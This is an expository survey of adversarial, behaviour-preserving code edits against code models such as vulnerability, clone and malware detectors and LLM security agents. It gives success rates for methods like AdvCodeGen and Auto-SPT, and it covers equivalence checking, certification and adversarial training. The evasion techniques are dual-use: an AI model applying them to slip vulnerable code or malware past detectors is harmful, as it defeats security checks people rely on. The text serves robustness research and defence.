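Tests can show that an edit changed a program's behaviour, but they can't prove that the behaviour stayed the same, and the test suites that come with benchmarks often cover few cases. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) uses 418 short Python programs and adds an extra test for eight of them, because the existing tests would have missed changes that only affect unusual inputs.

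Often the edited code cannot be run. Datasets for vulnerability detection mostly contain single functions cut out of large projects, without the definitions they need to compile. For this reason, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* does not claim formal equivalence. For clone detection and summarization, its evidence consists of static checks, a measure of similarity to the original, and human judgement.

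### Language models as editors

That attack, called Strike, uses a language model to insert dead code, rewrite loops and conditionals, and reorder statements. The side conditions are in the prompt, which requires that dead code not print anything, call outside methods, change existing variables or raise exceptions. A tool that works from a syntax tree can skip an edit when a condition fails, but a language model may not follow the instruction.

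*AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model more specific instructions. Its 19 edit rules change control flow, nesting, names and types, or arithmetic. The tool parses a vulnerable C or C++ function, finds where each rule could apply, and picks one rule at random for each block of code. It then prompts GPT-4o-mini with the rule and the code, and asks for a version that would still pass all unit tests, but it checks only the syntax of the answer. If the detector still flags the function, the tool tries another rule, for up to four rounds.

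With a list of 19 rules, 51.2% of vulnerable functions got past the detector, averaged over six detectors and two datasets. Asking the model only to rewrite the code achieved 33.9%, and asking it to rewrite the code to evade a detector achieved 30.2%. Letting the model choose its own edits worked less well than the rules, at least with this small model from 2024.

The attacked functions have no unit tests, so Jung and colleagues instead checked whether edits preserved behaviour on 160 C++ solutions to short programming problems.

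| Rounds of editing | Still compile | Still pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 157 | 147 |
| 3 | 152 | 145 |
| 4 | 153 | 149 |

Jung and colleagues report that 91.88% of programs passed the tests on average, but that is the figure for two rounds, and the average across all four is 93.9%. After four rounds, the number used in the main attack, 11 of the 160 programs failed. Seven of them did not compile, which an attacker would notice immediately. The other four compiled but behaved incorrectly. Jung and colleagues traced failures to renaming and changed types, and they acknowledge that the tool does not guarantee equivalence.

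The failure rate on the attacked functions could well be higher, because some of the rules are unsafe as written. The paper illustrates one rule, which adds a case to a `switch` statement, with this pair:

```c
switch (x) { case 1: foo(); }
switch (x) { case 0:; case 1: foo(); }
```

In a C `switch`, execution continues from one case into the next unless it reaches a `break`. If `x` is 0, the first line does nothing and the second calls `foo`. Another rule turns `if (C)` into a `switch` that runs the same code only when `C` equals 1. The C language treats every non-zero number as true, so the edited program would take the wrong branch on a condition such as `flags & 4`, which equals 4 when true.

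The language model may have corrected these mistakes when it applied the rules, since the prompt also asked it to preserve behaviour. But the success rates don't distinguish between correct and incorrect versions. In one dataset, the rule that adds a case misled the detector CodeT5 on 84.6% of the functions it applied to. Short programming solutions rarely contain a `switch`, which may be why every program passed its tests after one round.

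An attacker also can't determine from unit tests whether an edited function is still vulnerable. The edit may have removed the flaw even if the function passes all its tests, and the flaw may remain even if a test fails.

### Provers

A prover looks for an argument that covers every input. HEC, an equivalence checker by Yin and colleagues, works on programs in MLIR, an intermediate language used in compilers. It puts both programs into one e-graph and applies rewriting rules until the programs end up in the same group of equivalent expressions or the rules produce nothing new. It has 62 fixed rules for arithmetic and logic, and it generates rules for loops as it runs, after a constraint solver confirms conditions such as two versions of a loop running the same number of times.

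The largest program in the tests had 108,012 lines and took 2,305 seconds (about 38 minutes). Most loop edits took under a minute to check, although the time rises exponentially when a compiler unrolls nested loops.

HEC also exposed two kinds of error in `mlir-opt`, MLIR's standard optimisation tool. One involves merging neighbouring loops, as in this Python version:

```python
for i in range(1, len(a)):
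    a[i] = a[i - 1]
for i in range(1, len(a)):
    a[i] += 1
```

The first loop copies the first item into every other position, and the second adds 1 to each copy, so `[5, 0, 0, 0]` becomes `[5, 6, 6, 6]`. The merged version is:

```python
for i in range(1, len(a)):
    a[i] = a[i - 1]
    a[i] += 1
```

Each pass now copies a number that the previous pass has already increased, so the result is `[5, 6, 7, 8]`. The other error affects unrolled loops. If a loop's start is past its end, the original loop never runs, but the unrolled version can run once. Compiler developers make similar mistakes even though they take correctness seriously, so it isn't surprising to find them in research code for attacking models.

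HEC reports "not equivalent" whenever it fails to find a proof, so someone still has to look for an input that confirms the difference. Yin and colleagues guarantee that HEC never accepts two programs that differ, but they assume that all its rules are correct. A wrong rule could make HEC accept an edit that changes a program's behavior, just as an unsafe operation on an attacker's list could introduce one.

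Faultless, by Dramko and colleagues, runs both C functions on symbols instead of numbers and doesn't need a list of rewrites. After the line `y = x + 1`, for example, it records that `y` holds the formula `x + 1`. If it can't tell which branch of an `if` will run, it follows both and merges the results into a formula that depends on the condition. For a loop, it treats the changing variables as unknowns and compares one arbitrary pass in each function. If the loops start from the same state and every pass has the same effect, they agree after any number of passes. A constraint solver then checks whether both functions return the same values and leave memory in the same state.

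This method works on functions that cannot be compiled, so it suits datasets where unit tests cannot be used. It is also fast enough to check many candidates. But it relies on each loop in one function having a counterpart in the other, so it would probably fail to verify an edit that splits a loop in two.

Dramko and colleagues describe Faultless as sound, meaning that it only accepts equivalent pairs, but they list exceptions. The tool ignores the order of side effects, so it accepts a function that prints `a` and then `b` as equivalent to one that prints them in the opposite order. It also assumes that called functions neither read nor change global variables. Because it analyzes only one function at a time, it would otherwise have to assume that any call might change anything, and would then reject many harmless differences.

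Some exceptions are optional, such as a setting that treats integers as unbounded, which would hide overflow errors. These choices suit Faultless's original purpose of showing a security analyst whether a model has translated an algorithm correctly. An attacker who used it to filter edits would have to exclude any that reorder calls.

### Certificates for edits

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, use a short list of operations but don't trust the software that applies them. Their system, CertiBlock, cleans up programs in Scratch, a block-based language that mostly children and hobbyists use to build games. An editing tool proposes a change with a certificate that states the edit's type and location. The checker reads both versions of the program, confirms that they differ only by the declared edit, and works out every side condition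 itself. It rejects the edit if there is anything it can't read or decide.

One of the six kinds of edit removes a change to an on-screen character when a later change overwrites it. If a script moves a cat to the centre and then immediately to a corner, the game never draws the cat in the centre, so the edit can remove the first move. The first move has to stay if the cat is drawing a line as it moves, or if the script copies the cat between the two moves. Si and Zhang used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove a general theorem about such removals.

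Two programs are "equivalent" here if a player sees and hears the same things in both. Removing a comment therefore preserves equivalence, even though someone who opens the program to edit it would see a difference. CertiBlock states this definition explicitly, while many attack papers don't specify whether, for example, printed text counts as output.

The checker accepted at least one edit in 283 of 300 randomly chosen projects. Most of these edits were simple, such as deleting unused costumes and sounds. To test whether the side conditions matter, Si and Zhang built a version that removed overwritten changes without checking for things like frames drawn in between. It made 79 removals, and running the programs showed that 18 of them (23%) changed what the player would observe. The full checker rejected all 18.

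They also tried to get the checker to accept 4,278 altered edits, and it accepted none. Each alteration added a second, undeclared change to a proposed edit, such as a different number somewhere in the program. The test therefore shows that the checker detects extra changes, but not that its side conditions are complete. An earlier independent audit had found eight false acceptances in operations that had passed their own tests. In one case, deleting an unused costume renumbered the costumes after it, which changed a number that another character was displaying. Si and Zhang have fixed all eight.

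The checker that makes the decisions is 9,921 lines of Python, and no proof connects it to the theorem in Lean, so a mistake in the code could still let a bad edit through.

### Language models as judges

Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent is easier than building a prover and can be done in any programming language, but in 2024 the results were poor. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, built the SeqCoBench benchmark by applying more than 20 operations to short Python programs, some meant to preserve behaviour and others to change it. They scored models by average precision, which is high if a model ranks equivalent pairs above the rest. Since 42% of the test pairs were labelled "equivalent", a random ranking would score about 42.

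Seven of the eight language models scored between 34 and 51. The eighth, a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, scored 71, but the 34-billion-parameter version scored 47. Simple measures of how much text two programs share scored between 48 and 55. Some of the benchmark's labels may have been wrong because its harmless edits came from NatGen, although the researchers had unit tests to check them against.

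SCRBench, from October 2026, uses nine similar operations and applies up to five of them in a row. In every non-equivalent pair, exactly one edit changes the program's behaviour. Saghatchian and colleagues tested five models on 4,500 pairs, half of them equivalent. The models received an example and reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Correct overall | After one edit | After five edits |
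|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 98.9% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 78.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 58.0% | 53.7% |

Reasoning mattered a lot. When Qwen3 had to answer without it (and without an example), its accuracy after five edits was only 79.3%.

Overall accuracy is a misleading way to choose a filter. GPT-4.1-nano has the lowest accuracy because it rejects almost every pair. It accepted only 11.6% of the equivalent pairs, but it also accepted only 0.7% of the non-equivalent pairs. An attacker with plenty of candidates could still use it, though it would discard most good edits. Qwen3 is the better choice because it made only about 14 errors in 4,500 pairs and discarded almost no good edits.

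The benchmark is easier than the problem an attacker faces, though, because Saghatchian and colleagues kept a behaviour-changing edit only if the program then failed at least one of its unit tests. High scores show that a model can spot differences that tests already catch, such as a plus sign changed to a minus sign. The benchmark contains none of the differences that tests miss, for which a judge would be most valuable.

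A model can also reach a correct verdict with a poor understanding of the code. Mistral-Small judged 94.7% of pairs correctly but identified the edit that changed the behaviour only 54.4% of the time. Recovering the full sequence of edits would be even more useful, because a chain of behaviour-preserving edits from one program to the other proves that they are equivalent. The best model recovered the sequence for 39.3% of pairs, and no model exceeded 1.1% for pairs with five edits.

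A language model that checks whether an edited program is equivalent to the original is itself a clone detector, so edits like those of Xu and colleagues can mislead it too. An attacker who searches for edits that the model accepts may find ones that it wrongly judges equivalent.

### Proofs written by language models

A language model can also write a proof, which ordinary software then checks. The model may make any number of mistakes, because the checker rejects a wrong proof. Consider an edit that is unlikely to be on anyone's list:

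```python
def count_pos(xs):
    total = 7
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            total += 1
    return total - 7
```

One way to prove that this function is equivalent to the original is to run the two side by side and find a relation that holds each time they reach the top of the loop. Here the relation is `total = n + 7`. It holds at the start, when `n` is 0 and `total` is 7. Each pass either adds 1 to both variables or changes neither, so it continues to hold. At the end, `total - 7` equals `n`, so both functions return the same count. Finding the relation takes some insight, but checking the three steps is routine.

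Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked five language models to prove that two programs are equivalent. A model divides the programs into matching pieces and states, for each pair of pieces, what must be true before they run and what will be true afterwards. Software checks each claim and checks that the claims fit together. A model may leave a claim it can't prove as an explicit assumption, which a constraint solver or the model itself must then validate.

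One pair of programs shows why a machine-checked proof is better than an explanation in words. Both draw a row of the Mandelbrot set pixel by pixel. The original resets its variables `x` and `y` at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly answered that the programs are equivalent, but its explanation falsely claimed that `x` and `y` agree every time the main loop begins a new pass. In one run, `x` was 0 at that point in the original and 5 in the optimised version. The checker rejects this claim. When Opus 5.5 wrote its argument as a formal proof, it gave a correct relation between the two programs' variables, with separate cases for before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last one.

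The benchmark consists of 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages that Wang and colleagues designed to look unfamiliar. On the first attempt, the checker accepted between 36% and 94% of proofs, depending on the model, with an average of 56.4%. When the models could revise their proofs using the checker's error messages, the average rose to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%.

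The models contributed different amounts to the accepted proofs. On tasks that both solved, GPT-6.1 Sol left about 7% of the program code to assumptions, while GPT-6 Luna left 77%, so the solver handled most of the code in Luna's proofs. The models were also unreliable at checking their own work, accepting 27 of 411 claims (6.6%) that the solver had refuted. An attacker who lets the model that wrote a proof also approve its assumptions therefore risks accepting false ones.

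Some testers already keep only edits that have a proof. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) uses a rewritten program only if Lean proves that it gives the same result as the original on every input. If an automatic search finds no proof, the study drops the program without concluding that it is wrong. The remaining edits are trustworthy but may not be typical, since edits that are easy to prove correct are probably simpler than the rest.

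Language models add more to automatic search on some problems than on others. *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), a benchmark of equivalence proofs in Lean, first tries 481 one-line proof scripts on each task. Many of these scripts start an induction and leave the rest of the proof to a standard automatic method.

Language models can also help extend a list of operations by proving that a new operation is safe wherever its side condition holds. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers used the coding agent Claude Code to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of every program. They gave it high-level guidance and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the formal proof. Researchers could use the same approach on the operations that Hort and colleagues found faulty, and a failed proof would often point to the missing side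 condition.

So attackers and testers could, in principle, do without a fixed list of edits. A language model could propose any edit, they could try it on the target model, and only successful edits would need a proof. The main practical obstacle is the programming language. Wang and colleagues' languages are tiny, whereas a proof about a real Python or C program has to account for libraries, exceptions, shared memory and everything else that makes ordinary operations unsafe.

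Undecidability still limits what a language model can prove. Any tool that never wrongly answers "equivalent" must miss some equivalent pairs, so a proof system with a fixed set of correct rules has no proof for some of them. A language model may find in minutes a proof that a systematic search would take far too long to reach, but it can't prove those remaining pairs equivalent within the system.

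A tester looking for a proof that an edit is harmless also has no general way to calculate in advance how long to keep looking. The version of `count_pos` that first calls `run(H, w)` shows why. If `H` halts on `w`, the edit is harmless, and a reasonable proof system can prove this by recording the run step by step. If `H` never halts, the edit is not harmless and there is no proof. If a formula could give, for any edit, a length by which a proof must appear if there is one, someone could check every proof up to that length and find out whether `H` halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

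## What a small set of operations misses

A robustness score measures how well a model does against one list of operations and one way of searching through it. Let $S$ be the programs that the search tried, $R$ the reachable set and $E$ the set of all programs equivalent to the original. If every operation on the list is safe, $S$ lies inside $R$ and $R$ lies inside $E$, so

$$\max_{x' \in S} L(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in R} L(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in E} L(x').$$

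A tester measures only the number on the left. A more thorough search brings it closer to the middle number, but only new operations can move it past the middle number toward the one on the right. No list of safe operations reaches every equivalent program, so testers can't calculate how much a list misses. They can get some idea of this by adding operations and repeating the attack.

### Adding 20 new operations

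*Auto-SPT* did this for clone detectors, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate new operations. The researchers repeatedly showed Gemini five Python programs and asked for an operation that would work on all five and differ from those already on the list. The resulting 20 operations include "Nested Function Encapsulation with Dynamic Execution". Some change how a program stores its data, and others postpone calculations or pass them through a chain of generators.

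Gemini then wrote 20 implementations of each operation. To choose among them, the researchers ran each implementation $T$ on 1,000 programs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and computed

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(x_i, T(x_i))\, L(x_i, T(x_i)).$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the edited program passes its unit tests and 0 if it fails. $L$ is the distance the detector assigns to the two programs, from 0 for definite clones to 1 for definite non-clones. An implementation therefore scores well if its edited programs often pass their tests and those that pass mislead the detector.

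The last step combines operations by beam search. In each of ten rounds, the search applies every operation to each current version of the program, discards results that fail the tests, and keeps the five that the detector scores as least similar to the original for the next round. With 20 operations, it tries at most 920 candidates per program, out of about ten trillion possible sequences of ten operations.

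The researchers compared four lists. The smallest contains published implementations of four common operations: renaming variables, rewriting conditions, converting `for` loops to `while` loops, and swapping `if` and `else` branches. The next two contain Gemini's implementations of the same operations, one list with a single version of each and the other with five. The last contains the 20 new operations. The table shows the mean distance between the original and the most misleading version the search found.

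| Detector | Four operations, published versions | Same four, one new version each | Same four, five new versions each | 20 new operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

Snowflake Arctic Embed did almost as badly as CodeBERT against the new operations, though a tester who used only the published operations would have considered it the most robust of the four detectors.

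Better implementations explain a good part of the increase for CodeBERT, from 0.243 to 0.514, but added only 0.007 for EmbeddingGemma. Comparing the last two columns is the fairest test of new types of operation, because both lists have 20 entries. New types raised the distance by about 0.41 for both CodeBERT and EmbeddingGemma, and by more for the other two detectors. Adding more versions of the old operations soon stopped helping. Against CodeBERT, going from 12 versions to 16 made almost no difference.

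The averages don't show how sharply the results differed between programs. For CodeBERT, the distance with the new operations has a mean of 0.947 and a standard deviation of 0.218, which is close to the largest possible for that mean. Nearly every distance was therefore close to either 0 or 1, so the attack completely misled the detector on about 95% of programs and failed on the rest.

Unit tests are the only evidence that the edited programs are equivalent to the originals, and the search may favour edits that change behaviour in ways the tests miss. Even Gemini's version of variable renaming worked on only 760 of the 1,000 programs, compared with 989 for the published version. One of the new operations worked on 11 programs, although every program had at least nine operations that worked on it. The edited code may also look very strange to a human reader.

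The choice of detectors also limits the result. All four are fairly small models that turn each program into a list of numbers, and for three of them the researchers retrained only the final layer. General-purpose language models that reason about code might do better.

*Auto-SPT* also gives a formula that bounds an attack's strength by the diversity of its list of operations, but the formula fails for very small lists. It removes one operation from the list and divides by the greatest distance between two programs edited with the rest. If the list has two operations, only one remains, so all sequences of the same length give the same program and the formula divides by zero. The experiments are better evidence than the formula that new types of operation matter.

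The researchers estimate that designing and implementing the 20 operations cost less than $50, so a short list is hard to justify by cost, at least for programs that come with tests.

### The list can decide which model looks robust

The choice of operations can also change which model performs best. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim et al., 2026) tested six models that judge whether two pieces of compiled machine code do the same thing. Security analysts use such models when they don't have the source code. The study applied eight types of transformation to 620 compiled programs, producing 9,565 variants.

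One transformation reorders the blocks of instructions in the file and adjusts the jumps between them, so the program still runs the blocks in the original order. It lowered the BinShot model's recall, the share of matching pairs that it recognises, from 0.972 to 0.036. None of the other five models lost more than 0.067 in recall.

Another transformation, control-flow flattening, puts the blocks inside one large `switch` statement that chooses which to run next. BinShot still performed fairly well against it, but the recall of the model Genius fell from 0.952 to 0.279. This is probably because BinShot reads instructions in the order they appear in the file, whereas Genius uses a graph of which blocks can follow each other. Reordering the file barely affects this graph, but flattening changes it completely. A tester would therefore recommend Genius after trying only reordering, but BinShot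 after trying only flattening.

Some transformations barely affect any of the models they target. Replacing arithmetic instructions with equivalent ones, for example, lowered Genius's recall by 0.002. Testing a model with only such operations would make it look robust whatever its weaknesses.

Most of these tests try to make matching code look different. Uhm and colleagues also tried to make unrelated functions look alike by inserting instructions that never run. They chose the instructions by querying BinShot. With up to 100 inserted instructions, the attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time for each of ten target functions. A robustness score based only on missed matches would not reveal this weakness.

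The researchers did not formally verify their transformations. They inserted new code only at the start of functions, so inserting it elsewhere might give different results.

### Results for current language models

Newer models resist some edits that misled older ones. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tested three models on vulnerable code that an earlier attack had rewritten to get past GPT-4. When given no example, GPT-4 detected the vulnerability in 12% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 88.67% and GPT-5 mini in 94.67%. The newer models might do worse against edits designed to mislead them.

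Another relatively easy task is predicting a short program's output. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that most models handled meaning-preserving edits well on this task, though some frontier models unexpectedly did not.

Agents that look for vulnerabilities in whole projects are less robust. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could find a flaw in one version of a project and miss the same flaw in the next. In one case, the only change was that a programmer had moved a few lines into a separate function in another file. This suggested that ordinary maintenance might be a better source of operations than the usual lists of them.

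The researchers collected such operations by having a language model describe the changes in 2,047 real updates to C and C++ projects, then grouping similar changes. This gave 48 operations, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. They tested the 21 most common and compared them with six standard operations: removing comments, changing the layout, renaming, turning `if` statements into `switch` statements, adding dead code and replacing loops with recursion.

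The agent had to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, had a success rate of 63.3% on the original code. That rate fell to 45.0% on average after a standard operation and to 36.8% after one of the mined operations. Some combinations of two or three mined operations lowered it to 20.0%. Across all the agents tested, including one with Claude Mythos 5.2, mined operations lowered the average success rate from 32.8% to 19.1%.

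The mined operations did more damage individually. Zhu and colleagues averaged over operations and did not search for the most harmful one, so the longer list alone does not explain the difference between 45.0% and 36.8%.

Quadrupling the computation budget helped only partly, and the agent still did 19.8 percentage points worse on the edited projects. In about 80% of its failures it submitted an input that triggered no vulnerability, and in the rest it ran out of budget. But the agents that Honarvar and colleagues tested on altered security puzzles rarely gave a wrong answer, and when they failed, they had nearly always run out of tokens.

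The evidence that these edits preserve behaviour is fairly strong, but not proof. The researchers ran each project's own tests and replayed inputs from 48 hours of fuzzing, which runs a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs. They also checked that the original flaw could still crash the edited program. They tested only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved with a larger budget, so the drop may differ in size on harder tasks.

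These drops are much larger than the maximum of 6.7 percentage points that *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* reports for agents that fix known problems. The operations differ, but another likely reason is that agents given a description of the problem know roughly where to look. A few tasks accounted for most of the harm in that study, so an average can also understate how much an edit matters for a particular project.

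### Training on a list

Developers often harden a model by training it on edited programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained models on the most harmful version of each program they could find using one of their eight operations. To save time, they prepared all the program sketches in advance and chose only the words during training.

They then attacked the models with sequences of five operations from the same list. On one set of Java methods, the F1 score of an ordinary seq2seq model fell from 32.3 to 9.8, while the hardened model's fell from 37.8 to 29.7. So training against single operations protected the model fairly well against longer sequences and did not lower its score on unedited programs.

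The choice of training examples made a large difference. Against single operations, the ordinary seq2seq model scored 17.2 on these methods. Adding randomly edited copies to the training data raised this to 21.4, and training on the most harmful versions raised it to 32.8. The code2seq model improved less, from 19.6 to 27.5. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest it improved less because one edit can change many of the syntax-tree paths that code2seq reads.

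The sequences of five contained only types of edit used in the models' training. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested other types. They trained a separate version of each of six vulnerability detectors on each of 11 operations, then tested these versions on programs edited with the same operation and with different ones.

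| Training data | Average drop in accuracy, CodeXGLUE | Average drop in F1, VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited programs | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Edited with a different operation from the test | 3.2 points | 5.9 points |

When training and testing used the same operation, the detectors recovered 69.0% of the lost accuracy on the first dataset and 66.2% of the lost F1 on the second. When the operations differed, the loss was on average larger than with no edited training data, by 30.2% and 77.5% according to Risse and Böhme. These figures seem to be averages of the six detectors' separate percentages, which gives a lot of weight to detectors that had lost very little to begin with. On the second dataset, two of the six did slightly better after training on a different operation.

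Training on a random mix of nine other operations worked better, and the detectors recovered part of the accuracy they had lost to the one left out. That operation was not always entirely new to them, because several operations on the list are similar, such as different ways of adding comments. Still, the result is a good reason to train on a varied list and keep some operations back for testing.

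*Auto-SPT* retrained CodeBERT on the four common operations and found a similar pattern. Training on the published versions helped mainly against those same versions. Training on Gemini's stronger versions helped against both sets of versions, but only slightly against the 20 new operations. *Auto-SPT* never trained a detector on the new operations, so it is unknown how well that would protect against still other operations.

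A useful detector must also change its answer when an edit adds or fixes a vulnerability. A detector that calls every program safe would have a perfect robustness score against any list of harmless edits. To test whether detectors respond to changes that matter, Risse and Böhme collected 13,100 vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each. Detectors with standard training told the two apart with an average accuracy of 43.4%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the labels are unreliable, as Risse and Böhme could confirm a vulnerability in only 68 of a sample of 100 functions labelled vulnerable.

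### Certifying every nearby file

A developer can avoid listing equivalent programs by certifying a larger set that is easier to describe. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) does this for malware detectors, which read a file as a sequence of bytes. It certifies that the detector gives the same answer for every file within a certain edit distance of the original. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into the other. It is easy to compute and doesn't depend on what the edits do to the program.

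The method is a form of randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability $p$, and lets the detector vote on the shortened copies. Suppose that the detector gives the winning answer on a share $\mu$ of all possible copies, and that an attacker then replaces $r$ bytes. A random copy of the edited file lacks all $r$ new bytes with probability $p^r$, in which case it could just as well be a copy of the original. Even if the detector gives a different answer on all the other copies, the share of votes for the original answer is still at least

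$$\mu - (1 - p^r).$$

The answer therefore cannot change as long as this exceeds one half. The same bound holds for insertions and deletions. In practice, the method estimates $\mu$ from a few thousand copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

With $p = 0.995$ and $r = 128$, $p^r$ is about 0.53, so the detector must give the same answer on more than about 97.4% of copies. For 91% of the files in one dataset, it gave a correct answer with a certificate for at least 128 edits. For a 10-kilobyte file, such a certificate covers more than $10^{606}$ files, too many to test one by one.

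The median certificate covered 137 edits, close to the maximum of 138 that a unanimous vote can certify at that deletion rate. Deleting more bytes allows larger certificates but leaves less of the file for the detector to use. At $p = 0.995$, an average of about 50 bytes of a 10-kilobyte file remain, yet accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%. At $p = 0.999$, the median certificate covered 688 edits, but accuracy fell to 83.7%.

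The main weakness is that edit distance is a poor measure of how much an edit changes a program's behaviour. A median of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a file, and many harmless edits, such as adding an unused function, can exceed the limit. In `count_pos`, renaming `n` to `total` takes 15 single-character edits and doesn't change what the function does, while changing `x > 0` to `x > 1` takes one and makes it miscount.

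A certificate that covers the renaming must therefore also cover the miscounting version. This may be acceptable for malware, which usually remains malware after a small change. It is a serious problem for a vulnerability detector, because repairing a flaw sometimes takes only a few characters. If a certificate covers both the flawed and the repaired function, the detector must be wrong about one of them. Huang and colleagues give a similar example from ordinary language, in which "likes" is replaced with "hates".

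A certificate can also cover descriptions of programs instead of the programs themselves. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, summarise each file as 2,381 numbers and certify the detector against small changes to those numbers. To apply the certificate to an actual edit, one would also need to know how much the edit changes the numbers. The experiments are a fairly weak test of the defence, because an unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of malware after an automatic tool rewrote it. The protected detector did clearly better only when Giri and colleagues also added random noise to the numbers.

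### Giving equivalent programs one common form

Another way to avoid listing equivalent programs is to normalise each program, converting it to a standard form before the model reads it. A tool can normalise variable names by numbering them, but no useful algorithm can give all equivalent programs the same form.

As with code models, the reason is Rice's theorem. An algorithm that always finishes and gives equivalent programs the same output must give every program the same output. So a normaliser that converted all equivalent programs to the same form would convert every program to that form, and the model would receive the same input for every program.

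This form of the theorem does not apply if all the programs are certain to halt, but the same problem arises if the standard form must be equivalent to the original program. Two programs would then have the same standard form exactly when they are equivalent, so comparing their forms would decide equivalence. The edit with `halts_within` shows that no algorithm can decide equivalence, even for programs that always halt.

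A normaliser that preserves behaviour must therefore give some equivalent programs different forms. Infinitely many programs equivalent to `count_pos` must end up with a different form from `count_pos` itself, for the same reason that an equivalence checker must miss infinitely many equivalent pairs.

Partial normalisers can still be useful. Risse and Böhme acknowledge that standardising names would defeat some of their operations. But each normaliser protects only against edits its designer anticipated, and it can remove information useful to the model.

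A language model could also learn to normalise code without a fixed set of rules. *SemRep* (2026) trains a model on behaviour-preserving rewrites and suggests that the model might learn to undo unfamiliar edits before working on the code. But a learned normaliser can make mistakes, and the proof also applies to it if it is deterministic and always finishes.

Zhu and colleagues tested how well an agent can undo edits by telling GPT-5.6 Sol which operation they had applied and letting it rewrite the code before looking for the vulnerability. Its success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points on average for the standard operations, but by only 3.5 for the mined ones. The 25.9-point gain is larger than the 18.3-point drop that the standard operations caused in the main test, so the two tests can't be directly comparable, but the difference between the two gains is large. Names such as `v0` are easy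 to spot and replace, but an agent that knows repeated code has been moved into a shared function still has to find that function among the many in a project.
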